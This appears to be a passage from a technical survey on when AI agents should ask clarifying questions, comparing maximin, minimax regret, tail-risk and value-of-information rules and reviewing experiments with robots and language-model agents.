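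| | Dry | Storm | Worst utility | Largest regret | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | −60 | −60 | 10 | −30 |
| Long road | −10 | −50 | −50 | 10 | −30 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −2 | −52 | −52 | 2 | −27 |

Under maximin, the robot takes the long road, because −50 is the best of the three worst utilities. Under minimax regret, it chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one in hindsight. The bridge has a regret of 10 in a storm, and the long road has a regret of 10 on a dry day. Asking has a regret of only 2 in either weather, so the robot asks. An agent that maximises expected utility also asks when the chance of a storm is between 20% and 80%.

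The maximin robot would take the long road even if the ask cost were 0.01. Its worst case is the storm, and in a storm it would take the long road with or without an answer. The answer helps only on dry days, which don't count. In general, maximin values a truthful answer at:

min_θ max_a U(θ, a) − max_a min_θ U(θ, a)

The left term is the worst utility when the robot learns the state θ before acting, and the right term is the worst utility when it doesn't. In the delivery example both are −50. In the bowl example they are 0 and −100, so a maximin robot would ask which bowl the person meant even if it were already 99.99% sure and asking lowered its utility by almost 100. Maximin can therefore make a robot ask too little or too much, depending on whether the answer improves the worst-case utility.

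### Agents that turn down free answers

A maximin robot would lose nothing by hearing a truthful, free answer about the weather, but it can lose by hearing an answer of unknown reliability. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Bringing the wrong drink loses 100, and bringing both loses 60. A housemate offers to say which one the person wants, but the robot has no idea how often the housemate is right. The robot judges each action by its worst expected loss across all possible reliabilities.

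Without the housemate's answer, the robot brings tea, with an expected loss of 50. If the housemate says "tea", the chance that the person wants tea could be anything from 0 to 100%. Bringing either drink alone could then have an expected loss of up to 100, so the robot brings both and loses 60. The same happens if the housemate says "coffee". A robot that foresees this would prefer not to hear the answer, because either answer raises its loss from 50 to 60.

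Good's theorem shows that agents that maximise expected utility never prefer to decline free information. Wakker (1988) argued the converse in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, that anyone who violates a condition called independence will sometimes decline it. For gambles with known probabilities, independence requires that someone who prefers gamble B to gamble A still prefer B when a die roll decides whether they get their chosen gamble or some fixed alternative.

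Suppose someone prefers B to A, but prefers a one-in-six chance of A to a one-in-six chance of B. A die roll decides whether they get the prize they choose, and they may look at the die for free before choosing. If they look and the roll is favourable, they will choose B. Looking therefore gives them a one-in-six chance of B, when they would prefer the one-in-six chance of A that they could get by choosing without looking. Wakker notes that a version of the argument also covers unknown probabilities, and the robot with the tea and coffee fits that version.

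The argument assumes that the information changes only the person's beliefs, and that the person cannot commit in advance to choosing A. Wakker concedes that the argument can look circular, because a defender can blame any counterexample on a hidden drawback of the information. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that the argument relies on a formal set-up in which every probability distribution over the prizes counts as a lottery and all lotteries are comparable. Someone who finds the preference for A reasonable could also conclude from the argument that declining to look is reasonable.

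However, a later paper, *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991), shows that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition, even if the agent violates independence. In the drinks example, a housemate who was certain to be right would reduce the loss to zero. Asking can still leave a robot worse off when answers are vague or unreliable, as they often are when people give instructions in passing.

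### Regret when nothing is ruled out

Minimax regret leads to the opposite error. Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure which bowl the person meant, picking the wrong bowl loses 100, and asking loses 2. Acting has an expected loss of 0.1, but its largest possible regret is 100, compared with 2 for asking, so the robot asks. It would ask at any confidence short of certainty, because regret is calculated without probabilities.

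The value of information from a truthful answer equals the smallest average regret that any unaided action can achieve. Minimax regret uses each action's largest regret instead of its average. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so minimax regret is an upper limit on the value of an answer. When it is below the ask cost, asking isn't justified under any set of probabilities. In the harmless ambiguity between two bowls, for example, the largest regret from placing the plastic one is 1, which is below the ask cost of 2. A minimax regret above the ask cost is much less informative, because the answer might be worth that much or almost nothing.

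The rule becomes useful only after the robot has excluded some hypotheses, and a prediction set is one way to do that. With the cutoff of 0.20 used earlier, the robot that is 99.9% sure has one option left and no regret within the set, so it acts. If dry weather and a storm are both in the set, the robot asks about the weather, whereas under maximin over the same set it would take the long road. But the cutoff is abrupt. The rule ignores an option that scores 0.19 and gives one that scores 0.21 as much weight as one that scores 0.79.

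### Asking until the largest regret is small enough

A robot can also exclude hypotheses by asking. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, built a procedure around this idea for software that makes decisions on someone's behalf. The software knows how likely each decision is to lead to each outcome, but not how much the person values the outcomes. It repeats three steps:

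1. For each decision, find the largest regret under any utilities that fit the answers so far.
2. If the smallest of these regrets is acceptable, recommend that decision and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question that promises the greatest reduction, and discard the utilities that conflict with the answer.

The questions are standard gambles. The person says whether they prefer a certain outcome or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise. If they prefer the certain outcome, its utility on a scale from 0 to 1 is above l. The software can stop asking when regret falls to a fixed level, or when the burden of another question outweighs the predicted improvement.

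The difficult step is predicting how much a question will help. Suppose a robot can cook one of three dishes, and each could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the person. Whichever dish it cooks might be worth 0 while another is worth 100, so the minimax regret is 100. The robot could ask whether the first dish is worth at least 50. If the answer is yes, it can cook that dish with a regret of at most 50. If the answer is no, the minimax regret is still 100, because the answer gives no information about the other two dishes.

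Wang and Boutilier compared three ways to score such a question. The first counts only the improvement from the least helpful answer. In the dishes example that answer is always no, whatever number the robot asks about, so every question scores zero and the robot never starts asking. The second takes an unweighted average of the improvements from the two answers, but this can lead the software to repeat a question forever when it already has the answer. The third weights each improvement by how likely the answer is. If all values are equally likely, asking whether the first dish is worth at least 50 scores 25 under this rule.

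The methods were tested in simulated auctions where the software bid for three goods and had 27 possible decisions. Over 40 trials, the probability-weighted method brought the average guaranteed regret below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual regret below 0.1 after 5. The plain-average method had a guaranteed regret of 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than choosing questions at random. The worst-case method stopped after at most five questions in every run, with an average guaranteed regret of 0.8.

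The successful method needs probabilities only to choose questions. It judges decisions by their largest regret, so inaccurate probabilities can lead to extra questions but don't weaken the guarantee. The same is true of conformal prediction. When Wang and Boutilier gave the software roughly accurate prior knowledge of travellers' preferences, it found the best flight within four questions in every run.

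*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended the approach to plans with many steps. The person has a reward in mind for each action in each situation, but the software has only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It asks questions such as "is this reward at least 5?", and each answer halves the range between that reward's bounds.

To find the plan whose worst-case regret is smallest, the software proposes a plan, then searches for the rewards and rival plan that would give it the most regret. It adds that case to a list, finds a new plan that minimizes the largest regret across the list, and repeats until the search finds no case with more regret than the worst one on the list. It then multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often the proposed plan or its rival would collect that reward, and asks about the reward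 with the largest product, which favors rewards that are both uncertain and important.

In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. The reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. A method that always asked about the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original, but reduced regret more slowly. An agent that judged methods by information gain would have preferred the second one, though much of the information it gathered was irrelevant to the plan.

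The researchers also tried a problem in which software assigns computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. When they used regret to choose the questions, regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. Questions chosen by worst-case value covered 68%. Except at the very start, the regret-based questions even led to plans with better worst cases, because they narrowed down the rewards that mattered most.

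These tests used simulated people who never gave a wrong answer. In both procedures, an answer permanently excludes every utility that conflicts with it, so one wrong answer can exclude the true utility and make the final guarantee false. Both papers leave noisy answers to future work.

### Asking permission for side effects

Sometimes a robot knows its goal but not what it may disturb on the way. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot treats anything the person has not mentioned as off limits. It may ask one question about at most k items, and the person says which of those it may change.

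The researchers' first algorithm, DomPolicies, finds the items worth asking about. It first plans as if the person would allow everything, and the resulting route crosses the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, and the new route involves moving a box and opening a door. It keeps replanning with different combinations of the items used so far forbidden, until no new items appear. One box and one door in the room are not used in any of these plans, so the robot never asks about them.

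The second algorithm, MMRQ-k, chooses k of the remaining items to ask about. For each possible question, it calculates how much more another question of the same size could have helped under the worst-case permissions, and it picks the question for which this regret is smallest.

Suppose the robot can ask about two carpets out of three, and its safe route loses 10. A route over carpets 1 and 2 loses nothing, and routes over carpet 1 alone or carpet 3 alone lose 1. A greedy method would ask about carpets 1 and 2, because they allow the best route. If the person permits only carpet 3, the robot must then take the safe route and loses 10 instead of 1, a regret of 9. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, its regret is at most 1.

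Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random positions. MMRQ-k always found the question with the lowest maximum regret, and as k grew, it took much less time than checking every possible question. A greedy heuristic did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. It fell furthest behind MMRQ-k when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

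In this method, minimax regret affects only how efficient the robot is. A badly chosen question can make it miss a shortcut, but it never changes anything without permission. That protection requires the robot to have a safe route at the start. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers robots that don't have one. The aim is then to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

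### The average of the worst outcomes

An agent that has probabilities but worries about disasters can use conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. When α is 100%, this is the ordinary expected loss. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst loss the agent considers possible. For an action a:

CVaR_α(a) = min_t { t + (1/α) × E[max(loss(a) − t, 0)] }

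The best t is the value at risk, the loss at which the worst share begins. The rest of the formula adds the average amount by which losses in that share exceed t.

In the rare-disaster case, value at risk at an α of 5% ignores the 3% chance of losing 1,000, so a robot that used it would act. If the robot acts, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 3% in which it loses 1,000 and another 2% in which it loses nothing, so the tail average is 0.03 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 600. If it asks, it always loses 2, so a robot that used the tail average would ask.

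When every mistake loses the same amount L, and L is larger than the ask cost, the rule becomes another confidence threshold. The robot asks when:

p < 1 − α × c/L

This is the value-of-information threshold with the loss from a mistake multiplied by 1/α, or by 20 at an α of 5%. In the bowl example, the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.999. A designer could get the same decisions by minimizing expected loss with this larger loss for mistakes.

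The next table compares the rules when the robot excludes nothing. The ask cost is 2 throughout, and α is 5% in the last two columns.

| Case | Expected loss | Maximin | Minimax regret | Value at risk | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, even odds of a storm | Ask | Act | Ask | Act | Act |
| Harmless ambiguity between two bowls | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 3% chance of losing 1,000 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Act | Ask |
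| 3% chance of losing 10 | Act | Ask | Ask | Act | Ask |

The tail average handles the rare disaster well, but in the delivery example it leaves out what the robot could gain on a dry day, as maximin does, because at even odds the worst 5% of outcomes all happen in storms. The robot would ask only if α were above 62.5%. With this rule, a robot also asks about a 3% chance of losing 10, even though the answer is worth only 0.3 on average. A designer who wants protection from disasters may accept those extra questions, but they still take up the person's time.

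The tail average also violates independence, so it can make a robot avoid free information. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.4% chance of losing 100, and a safe route always loses 10. At an α of 5%, the shortcut's tail average is 8, so the robot takes it. Then add a warning light that is on one time in ten, including every time the shortcut would cause an accident. When the light is on, the chance of an accident is 4% and the shortcut's tail average is 80, so the robot would switch to the safe route. If the robot plans to look at the light, it therefore has a 10% chance of losing 10. Judged in advance, that plan has a tail average of 10, which is worse than the 8 for taking the shortcut without looking, so the robot chooses not to look.

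### Mistakes that cannot be undone

These rules apply to one decision at a time, but small risks add up. A robot that accepts a 0.2% chance of disaster on each of 1,000 instructions has about an 86% chance of at least one disaster. Good work afterwards cannot make up for an irreversible disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of those chances over all T rounds without ever observing them. The paper defines regret differently, as the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds safely minus the agent's. The researchers want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

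They first prove that no algorithm can achieve this in general. For example, situations might fall into 10,000 equal groups, each with its own safe action, and the mentor's advice about one group might reveal nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and guesses wrongly in about half of them. If each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, one mistake hardly matters. Over a million rounds, however, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

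The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, and if an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The second assumption is called local generalization. The agent learns which policies agree with the mentor by asking at random from time to time, and it usually follows one that has agreed well. This limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit how bad each mistake can be, it also checks before acting whether the mentor has ever recommended the same action in a similar situation, and asks if not.

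With n features describing each situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds grow as follows:

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one feature and a million rounds, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and questions in 10% of rounds. With ten features, the figures rise to about 0.52 and 72%, and halving the share of rounds with questions would take about four trillion times as many rounds. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but the bound guarantees little within the service life of a robot that needs many features to describe a kitchen.

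Avoiding catastrophe is also not enough, since a robot could often do so by never moving. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore added rewards and actions with permanent effects. In their example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If the agent can learn only by trying them, it has no safe way to choose.

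Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that chose the bad action would then count as successful, because nothing it did afterwards could make a difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and followed their own path. It proves that the average regret per step and how often the agent asks can both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Two 2019 papers, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, gave regret guarantees for agents that ask for help, but only when there were finitely many situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

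Like the 2024 algorithm, this method makes the agent ask when a situation is unfamiliar. It can therefore catch novelty that a confidence threshold misses, but it may also ask when every action is harmless. Neither paper assigns a penalty for asking. Both count the questions and show that they become rarer, but they don't establish whether each one is worth the mentor's time.

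## How have the rules compared in experiments with language-model agents?

The examples so far have mostly fixed the probabilities in advance. A language-model agent has to estimate them and also predict how people would reply to its questions. Errors in those estimates can outweigh a rule's theoretical advantage.

### Value of information against tuned thresholds

Dong and colleagues built their agent by prompting a language model, without training it. The model writes candidate questions, five at a time in the guessing games, and estimates every probability in the value-of-information formula, including its beliefs after each imagined reply. The researchers set the utilities and the penalty for asking.

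The experiments used two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. In an animal guessing game, the agent tries to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In a diagnosis task based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it chooses among 15 diseases. These two tasks share a single score, equivalent to ten animal games worth 1 each plus one diagnosis worth 10. In the third task, the agent sees five flights that a traveller chose in the past and predicts which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it shops online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt", and another model scores the purchase.

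The rival agents never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, were prompted to decide for themselves when to ask, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and compared their agent with whichever rival scored best at each ask cost. This is a demanding test because a designer would normally have to choose a threshold before seeing the scores. The table shows the results for Gemini on the combined animal and diagnosis score.

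| Ask cost | Best rival | Rival's score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never asks | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Value of information lost at the two highest ask costs. In the last row, it did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates should not expect that result, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the ask cost, and it can stop at any time. Unless it was unlucky, the agent must have overestimated the value of its questions. Looking only one question ahead cannot explain the loss, because that error makes an agent ask too little.

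Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables don't support this count. Apart from the two losses above, their appendix has 12 comparisons across both models at ask costs of 0.01 and 0.05. The agent won seven, tied two and narrowly lost three. In one loss, with GPT-4.1 and an ask cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the combined games, while an agent that always asked 20 questions about animals and 10 about diagnoses scored 14.40. Two of the 12 comparisons also use the same model, games and ask cost as rows in the table above but have noticeably different scores. A fairer summary is that value of information usually came first or close to it, without a tuned threshold.

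Raising the ask cost did not always reduce the number of questions by much. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini asked about half as many questions per animal game (4.2 instead of 8.5), but GPT-4.1 asked almost as many as before (11.5 instead of 11.8).

### Where the gains came from

The appendix scores, split by task, show that value of information did best on diagnosis. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal game and correctly guessed 15% of the animals. Its average score was −0.06 per game, compared with 0.01 for never asking. On diagnosis, it scored 4.65, compared with 3.38 for the best competing method.

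This result is surprising because Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases. The difference in stakes probably explains it. A diagnosis is worth ten times as many questions as an animal, so even a poor estimate of a question's value is more likely to lead to the right decision.

Two published games show the effect of the stakes. In one, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and guessed "alpaca" with 55% confidence. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept it asking until question 17, when it would have made the same guess. In the other, the agent was 90% confident after nine questions in a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. The threshold agent would have stopped there. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was worth 0.70 and continued to question 13, by which time it had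 changed its diagnosis to constipation.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of deciding when to stop asking. On diagnosis, Gemini was right 29% of the time when it always asked five questions and 30% when it always asked ten, so stopping at a better moment would hardly have helped that agent. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent was right 55% of the time after an average of 7.6 questions. It must have asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

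### Asking compared with being corrected

An agent can also learn what someone meant by acting and letting them object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this possibility into REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). They first tested it on ambiguous questions of fact, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on whether the person means the 1947 film or a remake.

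REVOIR represents its belief about what the person meant as five plain-language hypotheses, called particles. The model scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores become weights that add up to one. The model also proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts an answer and grades the draft against the hypotheses.

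When the person can correct a poor answer, the agent uses this estimate:

value of answering now ≈ R + (1 − p) × (R′ − k)

Here R is the expected score of the answer, R′ is the expected score after a correction, k is the burden of the correction on the person, and p is the weight of the most likely hypothesis. The agent uses 1 − p as a rough estimate of the chance that the person will object.

Suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to the 1947 film and 30% to a remake. A right answer scores 1, and each reply or correction from the person subtracts 0.1. If the conversation ends with the agent's answer, answering now is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the person can correct a wrong answer, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the agent should answer.

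Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an agent that chose questions by information gain and one that asked until entropy fell below a tuned threshold. Both agents used the same kind of five-hypothesis belief as REVOIR, so this comparison isolates the effect of the rules better than the one with stated confidence. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

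The researchers give fuller figures for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1. The table includes ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask. The smallest and largest budgets refer to the number of words a user is willing to read and write.

| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can object | Score |
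|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

These scores span a narrow range. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking and 0.619 when it was given the reference answer and only had to rephrase it. When the answer was final, REVOIR with the smallest budget gained about a third of that difference with two questions, while the entropy threshold gained about a fifth with four.

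The larger difference is in how the agents responded to corrections. REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could object. The entropy-threshold agent asked more than twice as many, because its rule ignores what the agent could learn from a correction.

REVOIR does need a setting, the word budget. It penalizes a message only for exceeding this budget, so the budget strongly affects how often the agent asks short questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the methods at different penalties per question, they used the best budget for each penalty, just as they used the best settings for the other methods. With final answers, REVOIR ranked first when each question subtracted more than 0.008 from the score.

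Leaving the decision to ask to a stronger model did not work well. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct rarely asked, which lowered its correctness, and it asked even less when given more time to reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film instead of asking or picking one version. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, but the grading did not penalise length, and a person who wanted one name would have had to find it in the list.

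### How realistic are the corrections?

A language model played the user in these tests. To check its judgments, nine people judged whether the same answers would have satisfied them. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten cases where only the simulated user objected, the answer conflicted with what the person was supposed to have meant. Real people may therefore let some wrong answers pass, which would make waiting for a correction riskier than it was in the experiment.

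The researchers also tried a simulated user who gave an unhelpful reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", one time in five. REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still had the highest correctness with two Llama models when answers were final.

In a second test, the agent cooked in a text-based kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR examples of users and their preferences. It satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. A policy that earlier researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about an eleventh as many questions.

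The penalty for asking a question in this test was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. The results therefore show that REVOIR can recognise questions with almost no value, but they give little evidence of how well it weighs a useful question against someone's time. The figures for the other methods also come from the earlier paper rather than from new runs.

### Measuring the value of a question

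In both experiments, the agent relied on a language model to estimate what each question was worth. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, calculated that value exactly for most of the facts they tested. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and an operator knows several facts that the records leave out. Optimisation software then calculates the minimax regret from not knowing each fact, h:

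Δ_h = min_x max{loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true}

The best plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 today, but the records list its usual deadline of 11:40. Not knowing about the change gives a regret of 0.353. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, but it doesn't change which plan is best, so not knowing about it gives a regret of zero. Tang and colleagues call such look-alike facts twins. An agent that understands its task should ask about vehicle 1's deadline and ignore vehicle 2's.

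A fact can also change the result without changing the decision. In a candy-blending task, using the correct price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the recipe stays the same, so asking for the price would be pointless.

Minimax regret is only an upper limit on the value of an answer, so asking for a fact with positive regret may still not be worth the operator's time. Ask2Decide does not assign a value to that time.

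The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. For the vehicle 1 deadline, it is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records and 0.007 if it knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, it rises from zero to 0.141 with that added knowledge. An agent that looked only one question ahead would see no value in asking about the ride limit first, for the same reason that it would not ask either housemate about soup or salad.

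Tang and colleagues tested four recent models and let each one decide what to ask. The next table shows the loss of each model's first plan and the share of facts it had obtained before submitting that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss if told every fact | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
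| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could mostly solve these problems when they had all the facts, but they were poor at finding out which facts mattered. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 39% of the twins and 37% of the useful facts. Each model was run only once, and the work is still in progress. The operator also refused to answer open questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might well answer.

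No agent in this test used value of information, regret or a conformal threshold, so the results show only how much a better rule could improve performance. Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver could rank an agent's candidate questions by regret, but they have not tested this.

In 79 sessions, 19 participants played the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in only 7% of its replies. Being told only that an answer is wrong identifies the right meaning if there are two possibilities, but leaves nine if there are ten. REVOIR's simulated user always wrote a clarifying sentence when it objected, so its corrections were probably more informative than many real ones.

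Feedback can also hide poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. Tang and colleagues therefore use an agent's first plan to judge how well it asks questions.

### A prediction set against value of information

No published experiment appears to have compared a calibrated conformal trigger with value of information on the same tasks. *LAVOIR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) comes closest. Its small model reads a customer's message, chooses which team should handle it, and predicts how much each missing detail would raise the probability of choosing the right team. The researchers trained the model to make these predictions by measuring, in simulated conversations, how much each answer changed the probability it gave the right team.

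One version asks when the predicted value is above the ask cost. Another asks when a prediction set contains more than one team, as KnowNo does. Both ask about the detail with the highest predicted value, so they differ only in when they ask. The table gives each method's average accuracy as the number of questions per conversation rises from zero to two. The ranges cover results from two ways of training the model.

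| Method | Kinds of request seen in training | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.61 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Confidence threshold, random question | 0.76–0.77 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Prediction set, best question | 0.79 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Value of information, best question | 0.80 | 0.62–0.63 |

Value of information did slightly better, by about 0.01 on familiar requests and 0.02 on new ones. This fits the theory, since the rules should mostly agree when every wrong team counts as equally bad, as it did here. On familiar requests, choosing a good question instead of a random one mattered more than which of the two triggers was used.

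The test is weaker evidence about conformal prediction than it may seem. Like Simple Set in the KnowNo experiments, the method adds options to the set until their probabilities total at least 1 − ε. The set therefore contains one team exactly when the top team's probability is at least 1 − ε, so the trigger is an ordinary confidence threshold. Yılmaz and colleagues tried seven values of ε without calibrating any of them, so the sets have no coverage guarantee. Calibration would only have chosen one threshold for this kind of set. KnowNo's own sets could behave differently because the second option's score also matters.

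When the researchers calibrated the model's probabilities more crudely, value of information's advantage grew to about 0.03 on familiar requests and 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. A single threshold works poorly if 80% confidence means different things for different kinds of message, and a conformal cutoff that applies to every message would have the same problem.

The predicted values were unreliable in another way. On requests where no missing detail could change the decision, an early version still wanted to ask 93% of the time. Yılmaz and colleagues reduced this to 8.6% by building in a limit that holds for any calibrated model:

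value of an answer ≤ 1 − Σ_y p_y²

Here p_y is the probability of team y, and the value is the expected rise in the probability of the right team. If a model gives 99% to one team and 1% to another, the limit is about 0.02, so the model should not ask if the ask cost is higher than that.

This was a single run of a small model with simulated answers, but the researchers also checked 918 real customer-service conversations. Showing the model the next exchange between the customer and the human agent raised its accuracy by 8.3 percentage points in cases where it would have asked a question, and made almost no difference in the others.

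### Combining prediction sets with the choice of question

Some researchers use prediction sets to choose questions. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, wanted their agent to ask the question with the largest information gain, but the entropy calculated from a language model's probabilities was unreliable. They replaced it with the average size of a conformal prediction set, using a result that links the two:

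H(Y | X) < λ + (1 − ε′) × log E[|C(X)|]

The left side is the remaining entropy about the right answer, Y, given what the agent has heard, X. The last term contains the average number of options in the set. The constants λ and ε′ depend on the error level and the size of the calibration set, and λ also depends on the number of possible answers. A question that leaves few options in the set on average therefore also limits the remaining entropy.

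There are too many possible conversations to calibrate a cutoff for each, so Chan and colleagues use random or simulated conversations to calibrate one for each number of questions asked so far. The coverage guarantee holds on average over those conversations and does not strictly apply to one in which the agent picked the questions itself. In games of 20 Questions, the researchers report better accuracy with fewer questions than earlier information-gain methods. On a set of interactive medical cases, the agent did about as well as a model that answered in a single turn.

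Like information gain, this method does not account for losses. The choice of question can also depend on the error level. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives an example of two pieces of information with nearly the same information gain. One shrinks the sets more when coverage is above 60%, and the other shrinks them more when coverage is lower.

*CrystalJev* (2026) uses value of information and conformal prediction for separate jobs in the search for new materials. A first model estimates the probability p that a candidate will work. Trying the candidate costs a, a success is worth 1, and consulting a second model first costs k. The second model can be worth consulting only if:

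k / (1 − a) < p < 1 − k/a

With a at 0.2 and k at 0.02, checking a candidate is worthwhile only if p is between 2.5% and 90%. Below that range, the candidate is too unlikely to be worth checking, and above it, a researcher might as well try it immediately. A conformal procedure then limits the expected share of failures on the final shortlist, if the candidates resemble the calibration cases.

An agent that works with people could combine the two methods in the same way, using value of information to decide when to ask and a conformal check to limit how often its unaided actions are wrong.
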